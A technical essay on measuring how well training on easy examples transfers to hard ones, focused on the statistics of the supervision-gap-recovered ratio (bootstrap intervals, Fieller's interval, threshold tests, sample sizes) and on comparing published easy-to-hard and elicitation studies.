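A confidence interval covers only random errors like these. It would miss the bias from a badly worded zero-shot prompt or an undertrained ceiling, which would shift the result of every repeat of the experiment in the same direction.

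### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average, where the simple formula works, but makes an exception for complicated statistics and sampling schemes. Both exceptions apply to SGR, because it is a ratio and each test question has answers from several training runs.

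Hase and colleagues put the results for each version of the model in a table, with a row for each test question and a column for each of five runs. Each run used a different random selection of training questions. The hard-trained table has some empty cells because a model can't be tested fairly on questions it was trained on. All five columns in the zero-shot table are the same.

Here is an invented table of a hard-trained model's answers to four test questions, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

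| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are 12 right answers in 18 filled cells, so the ceiling is 66.7%. The block bootstrap then repeats three steps:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that a question can come up twice or not at all. Use the same draw for all three versions of the model.
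2. Draw five runs with replacement for the hard-trained model, and make a separate draw of five for the easy-trained one.
3. Average the filled cells in each resampled table, and calculate SGR from the three averages.

Suppose we draw questions A, B, B and D, and runs 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The resampled table then has 8 right answers in 19 filled cells, so the ceiling is 42.1%. Hase and colleagues based their 95% confidence intervals on 100,000 resamples.

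Using the same draw of questions for all three versions lets their errors partly cancel, as they do in the real experiment. Each version needs its own draw of runs, because the first easy-trained run has no more in common with the first hard-trained run than with any other hard-trained run.

Drawing a question together with all its answers also prevents the common mistake of treating answers to the same question as independent. Five runs on the 333 hard GSM8K questions give up to 1,665 answers. If every run gave the same answers, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

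### What five runs can support

Taking 100,000 resamples doesn't make up for having only five runs, because there are only 126 ways to draw five runs from five with replacement, ignoring order. The resamples also can't include a training set the researchers never tried.

Five runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. On average, the bootstrap variance for the mean of five runs is only four-fifths of the true variance, and the method ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. If differences between runs were the only source of error and were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 85% of the time. The usual correction is to use Student's t-distribution, which would extend the interval by 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

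Evaluations with few sources of questions have a similar problem. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, and calculated a 95% interval for each set by resampling whole projects. With tasks from eight projects, the intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four projects, 53% with two, and 0% with one, because resamples of a single project are all identical.

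Qiu addresses this by estimating the variation between sources from earlier results and widening the interval accordingly. On the same benchmark, this brought coverage to 94–95%, even with a single project. An easy-to-hard study could likewise estimate the variation between training runs from an experiment that needs less compute, such as many runs with a smaller model. That would work only if runs vary about as much with the small model as with the large one.

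### Do the results reach 70%?

The table gives Hase and colleagues' results for Llama-2-70b with in-context learning. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from 0 if the true SGR were 0.

| Dataset | Hardness measure | SGR, hard questions | 95% interval | p-value | SGR, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.86 to 1.06 | below 0.0001 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
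| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.62 to 1.34 | 0.0033 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking required | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 | below 0.0001 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 0.38 to 1.56 | 0.0158 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA | Number of facts to combine | 0.72 ± 0.93 | −0.21 to 1.65 | 0.0788 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.19 to 1.39 | 0.0125 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

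Hase and colleagues state that SGR is between 70% and 100% for all six measures and that "these results are statistically significant". But their p-values come from testing whether SGR differs from 0, not whether it exceeds 0.70. With enough questions, a model that recovered only a small part of the gap could still give a significant result.

Only two of the six intervals for hard questions are entirely above 0.70. Both are for ARC, with "hard" defined by school grade or by the kind of thinking required. The results support the claim that easy examples recover at least 70% of the gap only in these two cases. For ARC with expert ratings, MMLU-STEM-5 and GSM8K, the results show that easy examples help, but not that they recover 70% of the gap. On StrategyQA, the p-value of 0.0788 is above the usual 5% threshold, so the results don't establish that easy examples help.

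The results don't show that training on easy examples is worse than training on hard ones either, because all six intervals include 1. The lower SGRs on StrategyQA and GSM8K could be due to chance, though they might suggest that easy training works less well when harder questions have more steps.

Testing whether the ratio differs from 0 can also mislead when a resample makes both the gain from easy training and the supervision gap negative, because their ratio is then positive. A test that counts the resampled ratios below 0 would treat that resample as evidence that easy training helps, even though easy training lowered the score. Comparing the easy-trained score directly with the floor avoids this.

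The p-values also suggest that the resampled ratios were far from normally distributed. For expert ratings on ARC, a normal distribution with a 95% margin of 0.36 around 0.98 would give a p-value of about one in ten million, but the published value is 0.0033. The two endpoints from the bootstrap would therefore summarise the interval better than a symmetric "±", which describes it poorly.

Including easy and medium questions in the test narrows most of the intervals considerably. All but those for StrategyQA and GSM8K, four of the six, are then entirely above 0.70. But these figures measure how well easy examples work across the whole dataset, so they don't make the estimates for hard questions more precise.

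The two GSM8K margins suggest that much of the uncertainty comes from something other than the draw of test questions. The full test has 2,065 questions, about six times as many as the hard part, and its supervision gap is about twice as wide. If the draw of questions were the main source of error, the margin should have shrunk to about a quarter of its size, but it shrank only from 0.60 to 0.39. The margin on StrategyQA fell by about two-thirds, close to the fall expected from its larger test and wider gap.

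On GSM8K, much of the uncertainty probably comes from which eight solved problems were in the prompt. Adding test questions would do little to reduce it, so researchers would need more runs. The published margin may also be too small, because it depends heavily on a sample of five.

### Testing a threshold without dividing

Researchers can test whether SGR exceeds a threshold, θ, without calculating the ratio. If the supervision gap is positive, they can multiply both sides of

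(E − U) / (H − U) > θ

by the gap and rearrange the result to get

E − θH − (1 − θ)U > 0.

The left-hand side compares the easy-trained score with a weighted average of the ceiling and the floor. It is a sum rather than a ratio, so a small gap doesn't make it unstable. If the errors in the three scores are independent, its standard error is

√[Var(E) + θ² Var(H) + (1 − θ)² Var(U)].

Setting θ to 0.5 tests whether the invented model recovers more than half of the gap. The left-hand side is then 55 − 29 − 24 = 2 points. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the sum is √(4 + 1 + 1), or 2.45 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a result at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, which is 4.0 points. So although the measured SGR is 0.70, the test does not show that the true value exceeds 0.5. The highest threshold that passes the test is about 0.28.

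The test comes from drug trials that compare a new drug with both an established drug and a placebo. It is used to show that the new drug retains at least a chosen share of the established drug's advantage over the placebo. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) describes a general version, building on work by Pigeot and colleagues (2003) for normally distributed outcomes. In an easy-to-hard experiment, easy training corresponds to the new drug, hard training to the established drug and the zero-shot model to the placebo.

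The test can mislead when the gap itself is in doubt. Mielke and Munk discuss a depression trial in which 50.0% of patients recovered on the new drug, 36.9% on the established drug and 29.5% on the placebo. With a threshold of 0.8, the weighted sum is 14.6 percentage points and its standard error is about 6.9, so the new drug passes. But the established drug beat the placebo by only 7.4 points, with a standard error of 7.2, so it may have had no advantage for the new drug to retain.

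Statisticians therefore add a first test, though they disagree about which one. Pigeot and colleagues first check that the established drug beats the placebo. Koch and Röhmel instead check that the new drug beats the placebo, arguing that it shouldn't be rejected because the established drug failed. For SGR, Pigeot and colleagues' check is the right one, because the rearrangement above assumes that the ceiling is higher than the floor. If only the easy-trained model clearly beats the floor, researchers can report that easy training helped, but not what share of the gap it recovered.

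Small trials need a further correction. Mütze, Konietschke and colleagues (2016), in *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design*, simulated trials with 30 patients in total. They compared critical values from the t-distribution with those from a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the patients' outcomes among the three groups and recalculates the test statistic each time. The t-distribution gave the right error rate for normally distributed outcomes. The permutation test, which doesn't assume a particular distribution, did better than the other methods on counts, such as the number of brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis.

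These formulas are for trials with different patients in each group. When models answer the same questions, researchers should instead calculate the weighted sum for each question and find the standard error of its average. With θ = 0.5, a question that only the easy-trained model gets right counts as 1, one that only the hard-trained model gets right counts as −0.5, and one that all three get right counts as 0. This accounts for any tendency of the three models to get the same questions wrong. If there are several training runs, the calculation also has to include the variation between them, and the block bootstrap is a convenient way to do this.

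Mielke and Munk also derive a rule for dividing patients among the three groups. When outcomes vary about equally in each group, the best ratio of new drug to established drug to placebo is roughly 1 : θ : (1 − θ). The same reasoning can guide the number of training runs. The zero-shot model needs no training, so with a threshold of θ = 0.7, the best split is about ten easy-trained runs for every seven hard-trained ones, if both kinds of run use the same compute and their results vary equally.

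### Fieller's interval

Repeating the threshold test for every possible value of SGR produces a confidence interval. It contains each value r for which E − rH − (1 − r)U is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Statisticians call this Fieller's interval, after Fieller, who began publishing a series of papers on the method in 1932.

For the invented model, the weighted sum is 7 − 10r points, and the ends of the interval solve

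(7 − 10r)² = 1.96² × 4 × [1 + r² + (1 − r)²].

The solutions, 0.19 and 1.39, are the endpoints of Fieller's interval. The delta method, the approximation behind the standard-error formula, gives 0.21 to 1.19. Fieller's interval has a higher upper limit because the true gap might be smaller than 10 points, which would make the ratio much larger.

The next table compares the two methods for different scores. The zero-shot floor is always 48%, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, with independent errors.

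| Easy-trained score | Hard-trained ceiling | SGR | Delta-method interval | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.97 |
| 55% | 58% | 0.70 | 0.21 to 1.19 | 0.19 to 1.39 |
| 50.8% | 52% | 0.70 | −0.53 to 1.93 | every value |
| 57% | 52% | 2.25 | −0.46 to 4.96 | below −3.72 or above 0.92 |

With a 20-point gap, the two methods nearly agree. In the third row, the gain and the gap could both be zero, so the data don't rule out any value of SGR. In the last row, easy training clearly helped, but the gap could be slightly positive or negative. SGR could therefore be a large positive or negative number, but not a number near zero.

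von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain these cases with a diagram. Plot the supervision gap on the horizontal axis and the gain from easy training on the vertical axis. SGR is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. Around that point, draw an ellipse that represents the uncertainty in both numbers. Fieller's interval consists of the slopes of all the lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, some of those lines are vertical or nearly so, and the interval is unbounded. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line crosses it.

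Some experiments provide too little information to rule out any value of the ratio, so an interval that includes every number can be a valid result. Several statisticians have shown that if a method always gives a finite interval for a ratio, its intervals can contain the true value far less often than they should. The delta method and a bootstrap of the ratio itself both have this problem.

Franz tested the methods on simulated data. Fieller's intervals always contained the true ratio about 95% of the time. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap achieved this only when the denominator was reliably different from zero, so Franz applies the three-standard-error rule to both. The methods can give very different intervals when the denominator is only just significantly different from zero. For one ratio from a published study, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the other methods Franz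 applied gave upper limits below 10.

Two of the gaps that Hase and colleagues measured may be too small for an ordinary bootstrap. On the college questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% without examples and 53.6% with hard examples. If the two scores were independent, that gap would be about 1.8 standard errors from zero. On the hard StrategyQA questions, the scores were 60.9% and 68.3%, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors on the same assumption. Both figures would rise after accounting for the shared test questions and fall after accounting for variation between training runs. We would need the original answers to tell whether either gap passes Franz's threshold.

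A small change would make Hase and colleagues' bootstrap safer. In 1995, Hwang proposed resampling the weighted sum divided by its standard error, instead of the ratio. Quantiles of the resampled values replace the 1.96 in Fieller's calculation, so the confidence set can still be unbounded. In Franz's simulations, this method worked as well as Fieller's when the samples were large enough, and it has an advantage when the data are skewed. Hase and colleagues' tables of questions and runs contain all the data it needs.

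Readers who have only the published intervals for the gain and the gap can still get a rough interval for SGR by dividing the first by the second. Von Luxburg and Franz show that this method is safe but gives a wider interval than necessary. To be at least 95% confident in the result, both intervals need 97.5% confidence. For the invented model, these are 0.7 to 13.3 points for the gain and 3.7 to 16.3 for the gap, so SGR is between 0.04 and 3.6. This range is much wider than Fieller's because the method doesn't account for the gain and the gap sharing the same floor.

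Fieller's method still assumes that the average scores are close to normally distributed, which is doubtful for very small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For a single accuracy, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with an initial assumption about which accuracies are plausible.

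Researchers can use a Bayesian approach to get an interval for SGR, since the Wilson interval doesn't extend to it. Each question has one of eight patterns of right and wrong answers across the three models. Researchers can simulate plausible frequencies for these patterns and calculate the weighted sum for each simulation. With few questions, the interval will depend noticeably on the initial assumption about the frequencies, so they should try more than one.

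### How many questions a study needs

The threshold test also gives a way to plan the size of an experiment. If the true SGR is higher than the threshold, the expected value of the weighted sum is (SGR − θ) × D, where D is the supervision gap. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of questions required is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / [(SGR − θ) × D]²,

where V is the variance of the weighted sum for a single question. For independent scores near 50%, V is about 0.25 × [1 + θ² + (1 − θ)²].

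Suppose researchers want to show that SGR is above 0.7 when its true value is 0.9, and the supervision gap is 10 points. The expected sum is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, or 0.02, and V is 0.25 × 1.58 = 0.395. They need about 6,100 hard questions for each score (6.18 × 0.395/0.02²).

| True SGR | Threshold | Supervision gap | Hard questions needed per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 points | 1,500 |
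| 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 points | 6,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 points | 24,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 points | 1,450 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 10 points | 2,700 |

The college part of MMLU-STEM-5 has 603 questions, far too few for most of these goals. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the number of questions needed by more than three-quarters, so a study with limited data may do better to test the lower threshold.

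Testing all three models on the same questions reduces these numbers. If the three models' scores have equal variance and each pair's scores have a correlation of ρ across questions, V is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement from 6,100 questions to about 3,050, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 1,220. The correlation should be fairly high in an easy-to-hard study, because the three models are versions of the same model.

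Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models and, in an example with a correlation of 0.5, calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. The example seems to contain an arithmetic error, since it reduces the variance by a third, while a correlation of 0.5 between equally variable scores halves it. Correcting this gives about 727 questions. Showing that SGR exceeds 0.7 takes more questions because the expected difference is 2 points rather than 3, and because right-or-wrong marks vary more from question to question than the scores in Miller's example, which are the probabilities that a model gives to the correct answers.

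For the hard questions in MMLU-STEM-5, the delta method would give a margin of about ±1.05 with independent scores and one run each, while Hase and colleagues report ±0.59. Using the same questions and averaging over five runs therefore seems to have cut the variance to about a third, though the comparison is only approximate because the two intervals come from different methods. A similar reduction would lower the number of questions needed from 6,100 to around 2,000, which is still more than three times as many as the dataset has.

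If a model's answers vary between attempts, researchers can also reduce the variance without adding questions by averaging the scores from several attempts at each question. In one of Miller's examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Four attempts per question then halve the variance of its score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, researchers can score the probability that the model gives to the correct option rather than marking the answer right or wrong. This removes the variance caused by differences between attempts but changes what SGR measures, because average probability and accuracy needn't rise together.

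Generating variants of existing questions, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a word problem, improves precision much less than the number of added questions suggests. Qiu studied GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of GSM8K problems from templates. With one problem from each of 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, were about as wide for the ten-template sets as for the 100-template sets, and for the ten-template sets they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

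The loss of precision depends on how similar a model's results are on questions from the same source. With m questions per source and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of a score is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent questions. Qiu estimates a correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by about 7.7. At that rate, 6,100 problems would measure a single score about as precisely as 800 independent ones. The loss could be smaller for SGR if each template is equally difficult for every version of the model. To find out, researchers can calculate the weighted sum for each question and resample whole templates instead of individual variants.

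## Reporting the comparison without a ratio

Most easy-to-hard studies have too few hard questions to measure supervision gap recovered (SGR) precisely. The same three scores give simpler summaries with more stable margins of error. The table shows these summaries for the invented model, assuming that each score has a standard error of 2 points and that the errors are independent.

| Summary | Formula | Result | 95% interval | Question it answers |
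|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the floor | E − U | 7 points | 1.5 to 12.5 | How much did easy training help? |
| Shortfall | H − E | 3 points | −2.5 to 8.5 | How much did the lack of hard labels cost? |
| Share of the ceiling's accuracy | E/H | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.04 | How close is the model's accuracy to that of a hard-trained one? |
| SGR | (E − U)/(H − U) | 0.70 | 0.19 to 1.39 | What share of hard training's gain did easy training achieve? |
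| All three scores | U, E, H | 48%, 55%, 58% | ±3.9 points each | How good is each version? |

The first two rows show that easy training helped and that the test is too small to tell whether hard training would have been better. The share of the ceiling's accuracy is also a ratio, but it is stable because its denominator, 58%, is 29 standard errors from zero.

Separate error bars on the three scores can mislead. The floor's interval runs from about 44% to 52% and the easy-trained model's from 51% to 59%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the gain excludes zero. Researchers who report all three scores should also give intervals for the differences, preferably calculated question by question.

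The gain doesn't show whether training on hard labels would have worked better, but measuring it doesn't require a hard-trained model, so every hard question can be used for testing. The shortfall isn't affected by a badly worded zero-shot prompt, but it can be small simply because neither easy nor hard training helped. Readers who have both can calculate SGR.

The share of the ceiling's accuracy tends to look impressive because it starts well above zero. Even without training, the invented model has 48/58, or 83%, of the ceiling's accuracy. If the test had four answer options, correcting for guessing would lower the easy-trained model's share from 0.95 to 0.91, while SGR would stay the same. When accuracy is high, the share also barely reflects differences in the number of mistakes. A model with 97% accuracy reaches 98% of the accuracy of a model with 99%, but makes three times as many mistakes.

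### When the summaries disagree

If two methods have the same floor and ceiling, only the easy-trained score differs, so every summary ranks them in the same order. The summaries can rank them differently when each method has its own ceiling or when the tests differ. The first two rows below are invented. The last two are Hase and colleagues' results for Llama-2-70b on hard questions, with the GSM8K floor calculated from the published SGR.

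| Method or test | U | E | H | Gain | Shortfall | E/H | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48% | 55% | 58% | 7 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning | 48% | 57% | 64% | 9 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA | 60.9% | 66.2% | 68.3% | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | about 7% | 23.7% | 28.2% | about 17 | 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

In the invented comparison, a developer who has only easy labels should choose fine-tuning because it gives the more accurate model. Prompting has the higher SGR only because it makes worse use of hard labels. Using the higher ceiling of 64% for both methods removes the conflict by lowering prompting's SGR to 7/16, or 0.44.

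For the real datasets, easy training appears to have worked better on GSM8K when judged by SGR and the gain, but better on StrategyQA when judged by the shortfall and the share of the ceiling's accuracy. Both descriptions are right, because easy examples helped much more on GSM8K, but the model also lost more there by not training on hard ones. On ARC, the shortfall was at most 0.2 points whether "hard" was defined by school grade, expert rating or the kind of thinking required.

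*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a study of machine translation, shows how informative a difference can be. Training on only hard examples instead of the same amount of easy ones raised the accuracy of translated terms from 78.7% to 89.9%, a difference of 11.2 points (95% interval 9.5 to 12.8). The study also reports a ratio, with a mixture containing a quarter hard examples achieving 71% of this improvement. The ratio is reliable here because its denominator, the 11.2-point difference, is about 13 standard errors from zero. The test wasn't limited to hard sentences, so this difference isn't a shortfall in the strict sense.

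Differences are also easier to read than ratios when training on easy problems works better. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. Training on levels 1 to 3 gave 29.0% accuracy on level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. With the model trained on all levels as the reference, the shortfall is −4.1 points. Training on a random set of the same size as the easy one gave even lower accuracy, so the shorter training doesn't explain the advantage of easy problems.

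### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Kordi and colleagues, who doubt that easy training data is enough, report only the gain over the zero-shot floor. Their study appeared in November 2025 and at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

They estimate difficulty from models' answers with item response theory, which designers of school tests use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues put language models in the place of students. They use the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

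P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. This gives difficulty its usual meaning in the field, which *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) states as the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance, and one whose ability is two units below it has a 12% chance.

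*Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) fits the Rasch model to students' answers and estimates question difficulties from about −2.9 to 2.0. On this scale, a student with an ability of 0 would get the easiest question right about 95% of the time and the hardest about 12%.

If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, so a "hard" question here is essentially one that most models got wrong. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with more parameters, for instance to allow for guessing, but these gave strange results. One placed questions that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale.

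The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
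| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Puzzles set in long stories | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

Estimating the ranking from a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order as using all of them. Two newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used for the estimates, also did worse on the harder groups.

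Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with this ranking. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, however, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08, and longer answers in MMLU-Pro went with slightly easier questions. The hardest group includes a 3rd-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest includes an 8th-grade question about the effects of dams.

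Some of the low correlations may come from narrow ranges of difficulty. The MATH problems are all from the dataset's top level and the ARC questions from its "Challenge" part, whereas Hase and colleagues also included the "Easy" part. Wrong answer keys could also make an easy question look hard, but Kordi and colleagues found only five mislabelled questions in the hardest group of GSM8K, less than 4%.

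### Gains that fade with distance

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, each time on a single group of questions. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine groups and subtracted the model's score on the same questions before fine-tuning. The gains form a grid with ten rows for the training groups and ten columns for the test groups. The diagonal, where the training and test groups are the same, is blank.

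Gains were largest next to the diagonal and shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups grew, eventually becoming losses. For Qwen2.5-14B, the model the paper focuses on, training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions helped on other easy groups, but the benefit fell quickly from the sixth group onwards. On BBH, training on the hardest groups made the model worse on easy questions than it was without training. Training on ARC produced almost no gain on any group. On GSM8K, gains carried over moderately well in the Qwen models but hardly at all in the Llama models.

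These results don't directly contradict a high SGR, because the gain over the floor is only its numerator. The denominator also depends on the ceiling for each test group, which would be on the grid's blank diagonal. Suppose training on the easiest group adds 1 point on the hardest, and training on the hardest group would add 1.2. The grid would show a negligible gain, but SGR would be 0.83. ARC could be such a case. If training on questions of any difficulty adds almost nothing, the supervision gap is probably tiny, and the small gains are little evidence of whether easy labels can replace hard ones.

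The MMLU-Pro results are harder to reconcile with a high SGR. If a neighbouring difficulty group is used in place of the missing ceiling, SGR would be close to zero wherever that group gives a clear gain and a distant easy group gives none. The real ceiling is probably higher than this substitute, which would make SGR even lower. Hase and colleagues also found that SGR fell with easier training data, from 74% with 8th-grade examples to 57% with 3rd-grade ones, but they found no losses.

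Kordi and colleagues could fill in the diagonal by training on half of each group and testing on the other half. In MMLU-Pro, that would leave about 600 questions in each half. For a fair comparison, the other training groups would have to be halved too.

### Why the two studies differ

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated how well models generalise. One of their three reasons is that human measures don't separate easy from hard questions properly, so an "easy" training set may include many questions that models find hard. This is plausible given the low correlations. But Hase and colleagues report that their findings also held for minimum description length, a measure based on other models' answers. Human difficulty is also more relevant to scalable oversight, because a question that people can't label reliably remains a problem even when most models find it easy.

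Their second reason, that ten groups allow larger jumps in difficulty than two or three, is more convincing and fits the pattern in both studies. Their third is that results from six datasets are less likely to reflect the quirks of a narrow set of tasks. This is a fair criticism of studies that use only mathematics, but Hase and colleagues used four datasets, two of which overlap with these six.

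The way the models were trained may matter at least as much. Hase and colleagues started from base models and got most of their results by putting a few examples in the prompt. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. These models rely less on examples to show them what kind of answer is wanted, so their floor is likely to be higher and the gap smaller. Kordi and colleagues also trained all of the model's weights, and their five passes through each ARC group came to about 75 updates, compared with 12 in Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs.

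Fine-tuning can lower a score regardless of how hard the training problems are. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did much worse than without training, so they replaced many of the solutions with correct ones written by the models. Some of the drops below zero-shot on other datasets could have a similar cause. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, training on grade-school problems and training on very hard mathematics gave average scores within two points of each other.

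The small groups also make individual cells of the grid unreliable. If scores are near 50% and the trained and untrained models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on a gain is about ±9 points with 117 ARC questions and about ±3 for MMLU-Pro. Small groups limit training as well. Kordi and colleagues left two further datasets out of their main results because models didn't seem to learn anything from groups of fewer than 55 questions, and the groups in MuSR aren't much larger.

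They also used one random seed, 42, throughout, so the grids don't show how much a gain would vary between training runs. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single cell because it recurs across models, but the seven models all learned from the same groups of questions, so they aren't independent experiments.

### Differential elicitation

Another way to avoid dividing by a small gap is to divide the gain by the ceiling itself. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, do this for reward models that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They define two scores:

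elicitation = S / T,

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

S is the model's accuracy on the target task after training on a different source task. T, the "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy after training on up to 650 examples like those in the target task, using whichever of seven methods works best. Z is the accuracy of a zero-shot rule that picks the response with the higher average log probability per token under the original language model.

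When the source is easy and the target hard, S is the easy-trained score, T is the ceiling and Z is the floor. The invented model has an elicitation of 55/58, or 0.95, which is the same as its share of the ceiling's accuracy. Its differential elicitation is 7/58, or 0.12. Even the hard-trained model would get only 10/58, or 0.17, so 0.12 is not as low as it looks. Dividing 0.12 by 0.17 gives the SGR of 0.70. Differential elicitation is stable, but it is hard to interpret without its maximum.

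Clymer and colleagues report that this maximum averages about 48% across the 15 changes of task in their benchmark. The best method, which compares the model's internal activity for good and bad responses, reached 12%, or 0.25 of the maximum. QLoRA, which they label LoRA, reached 4%, or 0.08 of the maximum.

The benchmark includes two easy-to-hard tests, and the table gives differential elicitation for both with LLaMA-30B. CRA, one of the team's own methods, searches the model's internal activity for a direction that separates true from false answers to the question of whether a response follows the instruction.

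| Training and test data | LoRA | CRA | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard general instructions | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Easy to hard programming | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

If random choice is right half the time, its score shows roughly how much room for improvement there was. On general instructions, the maximum can't have been more than about 0.35, so LoRA recovered at least half of the gap and CRA at least 70%. On programming, the zero-shot rule was already good, and LoRA trained on easy problems did slightly worse.

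These two tests are atypical because Clymer and colleagues chose the benchmark's tests from a set of 69 changes of task, partly because they were difficult for ordinary fine-tuning. Outside the benchmark, LLaMA-30B was trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are puzzles that require completing a visual pattern. It scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%.

They also warn that good results can be misleading. The fine-tuned model tended to do well where the zero-shot rule did, and the two made similar mistakes. In tests where the better response was less like ordinary internet text, the model often chose wrongly. For example, it preferred responses that disobeyed an instruction when the prompt offered a $100 reward for doing so. A high score on hard questions may therefore mean that the model has learned something that usually goes along with a good answer.

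### Several floors and ceilings side by side

Canavan and colleagues make a similar criticism of the datasets used for easy-to-hard training and for unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's knowledge without labels. They present their main results in graphs that compare each method with several floors and ceilings.

| Kind of method | Floors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No examples; examples with random labels | Examples with correct labels |
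| Linear probe | Probe with random weights | Probe trained on correct labels |

This arrangement lets readers compare probes with one another, so they don't mistake the effect of switching from prompts to probes for the effect of better labels. They can also see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of floor. The random probe has a slight advantage because the researchers use correct labels to decide which end of its scale means "true".

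Canavan and colleagues argue that standard datasets are tidier than real tasks and so make these methods look too good. In a typical benchmark, nothing stands out to the model more than whether a statement is true, the training set has about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has a definite answer. They built tests that each lack one of these properties.

In the mathematics test described earlier, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a professor in the prompt agreed with one of the two GSM8K solutions. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model responds to a feature, and a benchmark with only weak distractions would not reveal the problem.

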